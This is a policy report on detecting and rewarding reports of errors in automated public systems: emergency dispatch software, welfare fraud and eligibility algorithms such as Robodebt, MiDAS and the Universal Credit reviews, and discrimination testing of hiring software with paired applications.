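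The record of misses is also incomplete, because a missed shooting is recorded only if a 911 caller or a patrol reports it. But the alerts did tell police about shootings they might not otherwise have heard of, since nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. Officers also reached the scene of an alert 98 seconds sooner, on average, than they reached outdoor shots reported to 911. The gap of about five minutes in earlier public figures came from comparing the alerts with all critical calls, including burglaries. The department says the real advantage is more than 98 seconds, because people hesitate before they call.

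The comptroller later refused to register an extension of the contract, mainly on the ground that it broke the city's procurement rules. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* also repeated the audit's criticism that the company had an incentive to over-report and faced no penalty for false alerts. An error bounty has the same weakness if reporters can submit as many doubtful cases as they like without penalty.

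### Software that analyses emergency calls

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known trial, which took place in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. The trial tested software that analysed emergency calls second by second and could warn the dispatcher of a likely cardiac arrest. Because Denmark keeps a national register of cardiac arrests, the researchers could also count the ones that dispatchers had missed.

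In 169,049 calls, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%. The trial then compared confirmed arrests in which the dispatcher saw the software's warning with others in which it stayed hidden. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the warning and 90.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain, and they were no faster. They often failed to act on the warnings, and they had some reason to doubt them, because fewer than one in five was correct. If they had acted on every warning, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent a full response to 1,519 more calls that didn't need one, or about 28 for each extra arrest.

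Sending 28 unnecessary emergency responses is expensive, but a reviewer can listen to 28 recordings in perhaps a few hours. Software that gives too many false alarms for live use may therefore still be good at choosing which old calls to review.

There is still little evidence from live use. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published from 2021 to August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials. Eleven of the others built a model and tested it on past data, but none used independent data from elsewhere. A system can also be more accurate overall and still underestimate urgency more often. Wang and colleagues' system, described in the review, rated 60.8% of cases correctly, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists, but it gave too low a priority in 8.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for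 the specialists.

The second randomised trial tested software for deciding which patient gets the first available ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions in two Swedish regions when several low-priority patients were waiting. The software used call-takers' notes and the answers they had entered, not the call audio. On about half of the occasions, chosen at random, it showed dispatchers which patient it rated at highest risk. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs were worst when staff later measured them, or if there was a tie.

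Dispatchers were correct 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The difference between dispatchers with and without the software was barely statistically significant, and the researchers report that the significance could disappear if they changed the random numbers used to fill in missing data. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. By this measure, almost a third of decisions were wrong even with the software, so an error bounty that used it would mostly pay for errors that arise because patients are ordinarily hard to judge over the telephone.

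Iversen and colleagues tested software for recognising strokes on 2,980 past calls in Bergen. The software used a transcript of the call and the patient's medical history. It detected 81.0% of strokes and correctly ruled out a stroke in 79.6% of the other calls. It also recognised 9 of 14 strokes that call-takers had missed, but that is a very small sample.

Strokes made up 23% of the test calls, far more than a dispatch centre normally receives. In a more realistic set of 10,000 calls, including 100 strokes, the software would flag 81 strokes and about 2,020 other calls, so roughly one warning in 26 would be right. Using the warnings to choose recordings for review would still be much better than picking calls at random. The test used old recordings, so it can't show how call-takers would respond to the warnings.

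### Testing without using the live line

A public scheme should ban test calls to emergency numbers and refuse to pay for anything a tester learns from one. Such calls can do far more harm than an invented claim sent to a benefit office, which wastes some staff time. A caller who invents a cardiac arrest occupies a call-taker and may take an ambulance away from someone who is dying. There is often no ambulance to spare. During the trial by Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, almost a quarter of the low-priority patients who might have been eligible waited more than half an hour before the centre sent one. Hoax emergency calls are also a crime in many countries.

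Centres can instead test new software without showing dispatchers its advice. Both randomised trials did this for the control group, so the researchers could compare what the software would have advised with what happened to the patient. A centre can also play old recordings into a copy of the software, but if the software would have prompted a question that the call-taker didn't ask, nobody knows what the caller would have answered.

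In a simulated call, the scriptwriter decides what is wrong with the patient, so the right answer is known before the test begins. Torlén, Kurland and colleagues used simulated calls with 53 volunteer call-takers in Stockholm to compare two sets of triage rules (*A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*). Language models can now play the caller as well. Lee and colleagues review a system, built by Li and colleagues, that simulates both sides of a call. Doctors judged its advice appropriate in 91% of cases.

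Paid testers could use such a copy to check how the software handles different speakers. A later study of the Copenhagen software, also covered by Lee and colleagues, linked its missed cardiac arrests to language barriers, among other causes. Testers could read the same script in different accents, or with the hesitations of someone speaking a second language, and record when the warning appears. Testers reading a script are calmer than real callers, so the centre would then need to check its recordings of real calls for any fault they found.

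## Welfare: deciding which decisions were wrong

An adjudicator can usually work out what a benefit decision should have been, even a year later. The law sets the conditions and the formula, and payslips, tenancy agreements and bank statements supply most of the facts. The office can also still correct the decision, unlike a dispatch centre that sent an ambulance too late. Disability assessments are harder to check because they depend on judgement. Decisions to investigate someone are also harder to check, because there is no correct payment to compare them with.

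### Four decisions and the standard for each

| Decision | What the adjudicator has to settle | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Did the person meet the legal conditions on the date in question? | Identity, residence, income, savings, medical reports |
| Amount | Does the formula, applied to the true facts, give the sum the office paid? | Payslips, rent, who lives in the household |
| Overpayment debt | Did the office pay too much in each period, and does the law let it recover the money from this person? | The same facts for every period, plus what the person reported and when |
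| Selection for investigation | Did the office have a lawful and relevant reason to choose this case at the time? | The selection rule or score, and results for other cases, including some chosen at random |

For the first three decisions, the adjudicator applies the rules to the true facts and compares the result with what the office did. UK claimants can already ask for a similar check. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), explains how they can challenge a decision that was wrong in fact or law, including one based on earnings data collected automatically from the tax authority. A debt takes longest to check because the adjudicator has to repeat the calculation for every period. An accusation of fraud also needs evidence of intent, so an office can be right about an overpayment and wrong about the fraud.

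The designer has to decide whether an "error" means any wrong payment or only a mistake by the office. If Maria Lopes had started a new job and forgotten to report it, her payment would have been wrong even though the office had made no mistake. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) divides wrong payments into fraud, claimant error and official error. Official error covers delays, failures to act and mistaken assessments, provided nobody outside the responsible bodies materially contributed to them.

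These definitions can greatly change the totals. For Personal Independence Payment, the disability benefit, the department estimated overpayments of £660 million in the year to March 2026. It left out another £1,030 million paid to people whose needs had changed, because it would not reasonably expect them to know they should report the change.

When claimants get too little because they didn't report a change, the department reports the shortfall in a separate publication, *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system*. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* puts this shortfall at about £3.7 billion in 2024–25, compared with £1.2 billion of underpayments through official error. A scheme that paid only for official errors would not pay an adviser who found someone in the larger group, such as a disabled claimant who hadn't reported that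 their condition had worsened.

Selection for investigation needs a different test. Suppose software picks a man for review because of his foreign surname, and the reviewer finds that his payments are correct. He has lost no money, but the selection was still unjustified. If two households claim for the same flat, however, an office has good reason to check, even if it finds nothing wrong.

Being selected for review can harm the claimant whatever the review finds. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues argue in *Targeted Case Reviews* (2023) that even a review that leaves someone's benefit unchanged, or raises it, is likely to cause some distress. A scheme should therefore accept reports of unjustified selection, but it can't judge them by whether the review found a wrong payment.

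### How the United States measures errors in food assistance

SNAP, the US food assistance program, has one of the most developed systems for checking benefit decisions. Each month, state reviewers draw a random sample of recipient households. They read each household's file, interview the household, check facts such as wages and rent with outside sources, and recalculate the benefit. FOX 4's *USDA* (2026) reports that states review about 50,000 cases a year, that federal reviewers rework about half of them, and that states then correct the errors. The federal review exists because states would otherwise be the only ones checking their own decisions.

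The payment error rate adds overpayments to underpayments. If one household gets $50 too much and another gets $50 too little, the errors come to $100, even though the state has spent the right amount overall. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national rate at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for the 2025 financial year. The rate includes mistakes by households as well as by officials, and it does not measure how well any software works.

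Both kinds of payment error can now cost a state money. From October 2027, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits, depending on how high the rate is. A state whose residents receive $2 billion a year would owe $300 million a year at the 15% share. Some states may also face a separate financial penalty. Grocery Dive reports that a state can choose whether its 2025 or 2026 error rate determines its share for the first year. The states with the highest error rates can start paying later, so a state just below the cut-off for this delay could briefly gain from making more errors.

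The payment error rate excludes households wrongly denied all benefits, because reviewers sample only households that receive them. States review a separate sample of cases they have denied, terminated or suspended. Reviewers check whether the decision was right, staff followed the procedure, the notice was clear and accurate, and the state acted on time. A fault in any of these counts towards the case and procedural error rate.

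That rate was 44.5% in 2023, up from 23% in 2016, according to USDA. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* gives state rates for 2024, including 18.4% for Idaho and 82.3% for Georgia. These rates also count correct refusals with confusing letters, so they don't show what share of refusals were wrong. They also don't measure how much money the affected households lost.

The new charges depend only on the payment error rate, so they add to states' existing incentive to look harder for wrongful awards than for wrongful refusals. To help correct this imbalance, a state could pay reviewers to rework a random sample of 500 refusals, contact the households and publish how many should have received benefits and, separately, how many got a poor letter.

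### Britain's Universal Credit reviews

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Under a programme called Targeted Case Review, agents ask claimants for evidence, interview them by telephone and arrange for the department to correct any wrong payment. Claimants normally have two weeks to send the evidence, and the department may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline.

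Some of the agents work for an outside company, TP, and their role is close to that of a paid reviewer. They can examine a claim, but the department's staff must make any decision about entitlement. From September 2024 to March 2025, TP reviewed nearly 155,000 cases for about £42 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). That is about £270 per review, whatever the result.

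The programme originally chose claims using simple rules, plus some at random. In November 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose them. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes a spokesperson saying staff would always make the decisions on the selected cases. The department keeps some of the criteria secret to protect the benefit system, so a claimant may be unable to find out why the model chose their claim.

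A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the figures varied by protected characteristic. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. She said the department did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the trial, since a review becomes a fraud investigation only if an agent suspects fraud and passes the case on. But defining selection this narrowly can leave the public without the figures needed to judge it.

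#### The £1.7 billion

The spokesperson also said the reviews had already saved taxpayers £1.7 billion. The department counts past overpayments it has found, plus future ones it has prevented, based on an estimate of how long each would have continued. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives savings of £1,168 million by March 2025 if the department counts all the future savings as soon as it finds an error, but £581 million if it counts only payments that would have gone out by then.

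The cost of the reviews, about £358 million over the same three years, is not deducted from either total. The method also doesn't count it as a benefit when a review finds that a claimant is owed money. The £1.7 billion is therefore an estimate of what the department saved by stopping overpayments. The programme began with simpler selection rules, so this figure is not evidence that the new model saves money.

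#### What the 21% means

Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School object that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The department's own figures show the same rate, with errors found in 243,600 of 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025. That share fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third. These reviews took place before the trial, so the 21% can't be the accuracy of the model being tested.

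The yield, meaning the share of reviewed claims that turn out to be wrong, leaves out the claims nobody reviewed, so it would not measure accuracy even if the model had chosen every case. Suppose an office has 100,000 claims, of which 24,000 are wrong, and its software selects 10,000 for review. If 2,100 of those are wrong, the yield is 21%, but the software has missed 21,900 errors and found only about 9% of the total. Counting the correct claims it left alone, it has classified 70.2% of all claims correctly, compared with 76% if it had selected no claims at all.

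The yield doesn't measure wrongful denials either. The reviews cover people already receiving Universal Credit, so they miss everyone whose application the department refused. They also mostly find overpayments. In the department's random sample for 2025–26, 21 claims in 100 were overpaid and 2 in 100 were underpaid. Many of the errors come from claimants who didn't report a change in their circumstances. The published table doesn't include the number of findings that claimants later overturned.

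A better criticism of the programme is that choosing claims at random seemed to find errors at least as often. In 2024–25 the targeted reviews found errors in 20% of claims, compared with 24% in the random sample used for the national statistics. An MP had raised this problem in 2023, when both rates were about 30%. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports that he asked why the department should spend the money if random selection got the same result. The official in charge answered that the software could achieve a higher hit rate.

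The department now says the two rates aren't comparable, because the reviews look for larger errors while the random sample includes any error of more than 10p. It also told the auditors that targeting raises the share of claims found to have errors by about 12 percentage points. To test this, the department could give agents a mix of random and selected claims, without saying which were which, and use the same error threshold for both.

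The department already does this with another machine-learning model, which flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit that might be fraudulent. Caseworkers receive a mixture of high-risk requests and a control group, without seeing the scores. The department found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. But the model flagged more requests from people aged 45 or over and from non-UK nationals than the level of confirmed fraud justified.

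A comparison like this can verify a pattern of unjustified selection. The burden on a typical claimant was modest, since the median delay was one day, though people also had to find extra evidence. The department could not run the same check for disability or race because too few claimants had answered its equality questions. An outside tester would also need data on disability and race, or some other way to compare the groups.

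### Two failures that went uncorrected for years

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the system could make a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

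After lawsuits and criticism from the state's auditor, the agency reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. Some of those people may still have been overpaid by mistake, because the agency was reviewing findings of fraud, not just whether each payment was correct.

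Many claimants learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed. The fault would have been easy to find. If the error rate was already 85% in the first month, a reviewer who checked 20 of the software's findings at random would have found about 17 wrong.

Australia's government heard about the fault in the scheme that became known as Robodebt, and carried on. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with the income they had reported to the benefit office each fortnight. But the benefit rules used what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

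Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefit for the second half. Averaging their earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The software would therefore flag A$13,000 as earnings hidden while claiming. Unless they could produce payslips, sometimes from years before, the government might demand repayment of money they had been entitled to.

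In March 2017 a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Other claimants won on similar grounds. The department neither appealed nor changed the method. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were unpublished and didn't bind the department in other cases. Each successful claimant therefore had only their own debt set aside, while the department sent letters to thousands of others.

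Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then challenged the method in the Federal Court. After its first client sued, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court nothing to decide about it. The service brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

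The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, criticised the department's failure to act on the tribunal's decisions. It recommended a system to identify rulings that raised significant legal issues and bring them to the attention of senior lawyers. An error bounty could fail in the same way as those appeals, because the office may pay the adviser and the claimant, then close the case without changing the method that caused the error.

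### Searching for like cases

A public body should therefore have to search for similar cases whenever an adjudicator confirms an error. The adjudicator's decision should state the cause specifically enough that someone can search the records for it. In Maria's case, it should say that the office used the wrong person's wages because the software matched two people by name and date of birth without checking their tax numbers. The office could then look for the same kind of match to find everyone else who may have the same problem.

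In the invented benefit office, such matches produced 100 wrong decisions out of 400, and the adviser's report corrected one of them. The office could find the other 99 by reading the remaining 399 files. It should stop using the rule while it searches, so that the list doesn't keep growing, and correct the wrong decisions without waiting for claimants to apply. It should also read some files outside the list, in case the cause is broader than the adjudicator thought.

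Finding every case affected by an error can be slow. Flawed official guidance led the department to record overpayments of carer's allowance that had not occurred, and it undertook to correct an estimated 26,000 cases. The Public Accounts Committee heard that staff would have to review 200,000 cases to find them all, which would take around two years. A scheme needs a budget for this work before it starts paying for reports, and someone with the power to make the office do it.

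The search may also find people who were overpaid, such as the other Maria Lopes. If the office pursues them for past overpayments it caused, an adviser may hesitate to report the next error for fear of harming other clients. The office should state in advance whether it will recover such money. It could correct future payments but write off past overpayments that the claimant could not reasonably have noticed.

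*Reforming Benefits Decision Making* (2024), a report by the legal charity JUSTICE and the UK's Administrative Justice Council, says the Department for Work and Pensions accepted that individual errors should not have happened. But the report warns that repeated, systemic errors continue to cause unnecessary hardship.

### What live tests can reveal

Amsterdam tried to avoid such mistakes when it built Smart Check, software to identify welfare applications that deserved further investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city left out characteristics such as gender and nationality and tested the software for bias on past cases. It also consulted outside experts and a council that represented benefit recipients, but the council still opposed the project.

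Early tests found that the software wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers adjusted the weight they gave to different groups in the training data, and the gap shrank. In a 2023 pilot on about 1,600 real applications, the software was still biased, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The pilot also didn't show that the software could do better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned the project.

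One possible reason is that Smart Check was trained on past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases because something looked suspicious, so the cases differed from ordinary applications. A correction that worked on them would not necessarily work on new applications. The pilot was also fairly small, so it gives better evidence that the adjustment failed than of the exact size of the new bias.

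The preparations still had some value. Without the bias tests, the city might not have known what to measure in the pilot, and without agreed standards it might have found reasons to continue. But the pilot also put people through unnecessary investigations, so such trials should be short and small, and officials should decide before they begin which results would end them. In the Universal Credit trial, the department's permanent secretary said it would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected. It would be easier to hold the department to a published threshold than to that statement.

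A successful pilot doesn't guarantee a safe rollout if officials change the system in between. The UK's tax authority, HMRC, matched Child Benefit records with airline travel data to find claimants who had left the country. Its 2024 pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in wrong payments. Before the first full rollout in August 2025, officials removed an early check of whether each claimant was on a UK payroll.

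By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, of whom more than 8,000 were genuine and eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC later restored the payroll check and now gives people a month to prove their eligibility before stopping their payments. It counted £60 million in savings from the rollout. By April 2026, it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants.

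Paid testers could have helped before anyone lost money. They might have used invented records for a parent whose return flight from a short holiday was missing from the data, but whose payslips showed that they were working in the UK. The pilot version should have kept paying this parent, while the rollout version would probably have suspended the payment. Rerunning the same cases after every change is cheap and requires another live trial only if the results differ.

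### Paying for help with benefit appeals

Public money can also help claimants challenge decisions about their own benefits. In England and Wales, legal aid used to pay for advice on ordinary benefit appeals, though not usually for a representative at the tribunal hearing. The government withdrew most of this funding in April 2013 but kept it for some appeals on points of law in the higher courts and tribunals. It is hard to find a publicly funded service with recent data on success rates, costs and how advisers chose their cases.

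In their 1989 study of British tribunals, Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn estimated that having a representative raised an appellant's chance of success in social security cases from 30% to 48%. They tried to allow for other differences between cases, but may have missed some of what advisers consider when deciding whom to help. Tribunals have also changed since then, and many panels now do more to help people who come without a representative.

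In a randomised trial, advisers can't choose the strongest cases. James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak published one in 2012, in which a law school clinic in Massachusetts offered help at random to people with unemployment benefit appeals. About three-quarters of claimants won whether or not they were offered help, and the offer delayed the decision by around two weeks.

The trial had only 207 cases, and many people in the comparison group found a lawyer elsewhere, so it could have missed a worthwhile effect. It measured the effect of this clinic's offer rather than the effect of having a representative. The people who contacted the clinic may also have been unusually able to manage an appeal, or have had good cases to begin with. Someone who has given up because the letter makes no sense, as Maria did at first, might benefit much more.

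Estimates of value for money are weaker still. Citizens Advice calculated in 2010 that every £1 of legal aid spent on benefits advice could save the state £8.80, mainly by preventing later problems such as poor health and lost housing. The calculation relied on assumptions about how many of those problems the advice would prevent, not on a comparison of similar people who had and had not received advice.

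A funder who looks for a high success rate can choose the wrong cases. Suppose help costs £300 per appeal. Claimants with strong cases win 80% of the time alone and 90% with an adviser, while those with less certain cases win 25% alone and 50% with an adviser. An adviser who takes 100 strong cases wins 90, but the help adds only 10 wins, at £3,000 each. An adviser who takes 100 less certain cases wins only 50, but the help adds 25 wins, at £1,200 each.

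Paying advisers only when they win would push them towards strong cases. A funder could instead pay for each suitable appeal and choose applicants by lottery if there are more than it has places for. Comparing the applicants who were chosen with those who weren't would then show how many decisions the funding had changed, provided the funder also recorded who found help elsewhere.

The funder should keep some money for test cases that don't enter the lottery. Amato's case cost far more than an ordinary benefit appeal but counted as a single win. It was valuable because hundreds of thousands of other debts relied on the same method.

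## Hiring and work allocation: deciding which decisions were wrong

Most hiring errors are harder to prove than the mistake that stopped Maria Lopes's benefit. Everyone who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, but a job usually goes to one applicant, however many are qualified, and the others are entitled only to fair consideration. Similar problems arise when an employment office ranks jobseekers for support, or when a delivery app chooses which courier gets an order.

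### Why one rejection rarely proves an error

Suppose 200 people apply for a clerk's post at a city council, which uses software to score the applications and interviews the top ten. The software rejects one applicant because it failed to find her diploma in a scanned certificate. An adjudicator can confirm that error from the job advertisement and the certificate. Another applicant scores 71, one point too low for an interview. He suspects he missed out because of his age, but the council can reply that the others had more experience, and an adjudicator can't settle the matter from his file alone.

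A long run of rejections is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong, because the applicant may have faced strong competition. In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, a man alleges that software supplied by Workday discriminated against older applicants. According to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*, he says he submitted over 150 applications through Workday's website without success. A federal court let the claim proceed, and in May 2025 it conditionally allowed other older applicants to join, but neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

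An employer's own records may reveal a pattern if they are good enough. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency. The agency's analysts use an outside company's software to search for candidates, then choose a shortlist for the employer. Men and women reached the shortlist at almost the same rate overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the women's rate was 79% of the men's. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, though people that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

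The agency did not record which candidates the software had left out of the search results, or why analysts chose some profiles and not others. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, which might explain part of the gap between men and women. A paid reviewer therefore could not tell from these files which women should have been shortlisted.

### How to run a paired test

A paid tester creates the comparison that the records lack by writing two applications of equal quality that differ in one trait, such as whether the name suggests a French or a North African background. The tester sends both to the same vacancy and notes which get a callback, meaning an invitation to an interview or a request to talk. After many vacancies, the organiser compares the two callback rates and tests whether chance could explain the difference.

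Two identical CVs would arouse suspicion, so testers usually write two equivalent versions and decide at random which version carries which name and which is sent first. A name may suggest social class as well as origin, so the organiser should ask people beforehand what they infer from it. The organiser should also decide in advance how long to wait for a reply and what counts as a callback. Testers should decline any interview at once so that a real applicant can have the place.

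Suppose testers send one pair of applications to each of 1,000 employers. Application A gets a callback 12% of the time and application B 9% of the time. The organiser also needs to know how often employers called back both.

| | B called back | B not called back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A called back** | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **A not called back** | 30 | 850 | 880 |
| **Total** | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

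The suitable test for paired data like these is McNemar's test, which uses only the 90 pairs that the employer treated differently. If the name made no difference, about half of the 90 should favour A and half B. The organiser squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

The estimated gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 2 of 1,000 such tests.

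A public body should publish the whole table, because this result cannot be calculated from the callback rates alone. If no employer had called both applicants back, the same rates of 12% and 9% would have meant 120 pairs favouring A and 90 favouring B. The result would then have been 4.3, and chance would produce a result at least that large about four times in 100.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the testers had sent ten pairs to each of 100 employers, one biased recruiter could have affected ten results. With a correlation of only 0.2 between results from the same employer, the test statistic would fall from 10 to about 3.6, and the result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The organiser can avoid this by sending each employer only one pair, or by choosing a test that allows for the grouping.

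Even a clear result doesn't show which rejections were wrong. Some employers would have favoured one application by chance, perhaps because the recruiter stopped reading after finding enough good candidates. If chance explains the 30 pairs that favoured B, it probably also explains about 30 of the 60 that favoured A. The name would then explain the other 30, but nobody can tell which 30. The applicants are also invented, so employers have no real person's application to reconsider.

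In a well-known US study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used the method on a larger scale, sending four résumés in response to each of over 1,300 job advertisements. Résumés with typically white names got a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for typically Black names. That is 50% more callbacks for white names, or a third fewer for Black names. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes the result as 50% fewer for Black applicants, an easy mistake that a public report should avoid.

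Vecchione and colleagues also warn that a callback is only one stage of hiring. They cite an analysis of over 100 tests for racial discrimination, of which only 13 went as far as job offers. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. These tests also miss jobs that people get through friends.

### Governments that have paid for testing

US housing agencies have the longest experience with matched testing. In 1977 the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas, in which matched Black and white testers asked about homes to rent or buy. In the department's 2012 study, researchers ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 areas, and agents mentioned about 11% fewer available homes to Black renters than to white renters. The department has also funded local groups to test particular landlords.

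Its rules for those groups have barred testers from having an economic interest in the outcome, apart from any damages they may recover for their own injuries. An error bounty for testers would break that rule. A tester paid only for finding discrimination would have a reason to exaggerate it, and the landlord's lawyer would point this out in court.

The tests can also support lawsuits. US housing law forbids an agent to lie to "any person", because of that person's race, about whether a home is available. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester who had received false information could sue, even though she had never intended to rent. The white tester had been told the truth, so he could not sue on that ground.

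Employment testing has had less official support in the United States. In 1989 the Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran 360 paired tests in Chicago and San Diego for Congress's audit office. Congress wanted to know whether new penalties for hiring unauthorised immigrants had led employers to discriminate. White non-Hispanic testers received 52% more job offers than matched Hispanic testers. Nobody had run comparable tests before the penalties were introduced, so the results could not show that the penalties had caused the discrimination.

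In 1997 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, gave two organisations a small budget for pilot tests, but it dropped the work after opposition in Congress. A federal appeals court in Chicago ruled in 2000 that testers could sue under the main employment discrimination law, while one in Washington had been much more restrictive in 1994.

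In 2016, France's labour ministry had testers send two applications for each of about 1,500 jobs at 40 large companies, one with a name that suggested French origins and one with a name that suggested North African origins. Recruiters showed interest in 47% of the applications with French names and 36% of those with North African names. The ministry discussed the results with the companies and later publicly named two of them.

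The overall gap was clear, but there were only about 38 pairs per company. A company with the average gap would have favoured the French-sounding name about four more times than the other, which could easily be chance. A government that plans to name companies therefore needs many more pairs per company than a national estimate requires. After a later round of tests, the government named seven companies in 2020, and several disputed the method.

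French criminal law has expressly accepted evidence from testing since 2006. The provision covers real people who apply to expose discrimination, so it fits tests with live testers better than tests with invented CVs. The ministry used its own results for publicity and to pressure the companies, not to prosecute them.

Since 2018, Belgium's federal labour inspectors have been able to pose as applicants or customers to check for discrimination. At first they needed a complaint or report, supporting evidence from data analysis and a prosecutor's approval. They rarely used the power, and parliament loosened the conditions in 2022. The original rules protected employers from being tested without good reason, but they also required inspectors to have strong signs of discrimination before they could test for it.

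There is little good evidence on whether testing changes behaviour. In Ghent, Belgium, researchers recorded a sharp fall in discrimination by letting agents after the city announced that it was testing them, but they had no similar city for comparison. In New York, Albert Fang, Andrew Guess and Macartan Humphreys tested nearly 700 landlords and randomly chose some to receive a city message about the law and its penalties. They found suggestive evidence that the message reduced discrimination against Hispanic renters, but not against Black renters. Both studies concern housing, and recruiters may respond differently.

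### When software reads the applications

A public body that owns its hiring software can test it without sending invented applicants to its recruiters. Suppose applicants need a score of 72 for an interview, and a real application scored 69. The agency changes only the name on the application, and the score rises to 74. If the software always gives the same score to the same text, this one comparison proves that the applicant missed an interview because of the name. The same test wouldn't work on a human recruiter, because the first reading would affect the second.

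Some newer tools use language models whose answers vary from one run to the next. For these, the agency would need to run each version perhaps 20 times and compare the averages. If the software ranks applicants against each other, the agency also has to keep the other applicants the same. Changing only the name won't reveal every fault, because software can pick up a person's background from other details. Illinois, for example, now prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Testers should therefore vary addresses and career breaks in separate tests.

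The software should be tested with the settings the agency uses. Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over Amazon's face recognition product. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that the product had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have required 99% confidence for a match, and the ACLU replied that it had used the default setting of 80%. Hiring software has a similar setting, the cut-off score, and a small bias may matter much more at one cut-off than at another.

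Outside testers have a harder job because they see only whether the employer replies, so they can't tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected an application. Websites may also detect duplicate CVs, ask for proof of identity or forbid false accounts. If hundreds of employers use the same product, a fault in it will affect all their results, so the test may give good evidence about that product but much weaker evidence about employers in general. Before paying outsiders for such tests, a public body should get the employer's permission or establish that the tests are legal.

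### New York City's complaint line

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, regulates software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. Employers that use it must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The audit does not establish whether any individual should have got an interview. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers don't have to act on the results under the city's guidance.

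The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller (not the city comptroller, who examined ShotSpotter) published an audit of its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports two complaints over those two years.

The auditors tested the city's 311 helpline by making 12 calls as if to complain about hiring software, and only three reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Twelve calls are too few to give a precise failure rate, but they are enough to show that the lack of complaints was not evidence of compliance.

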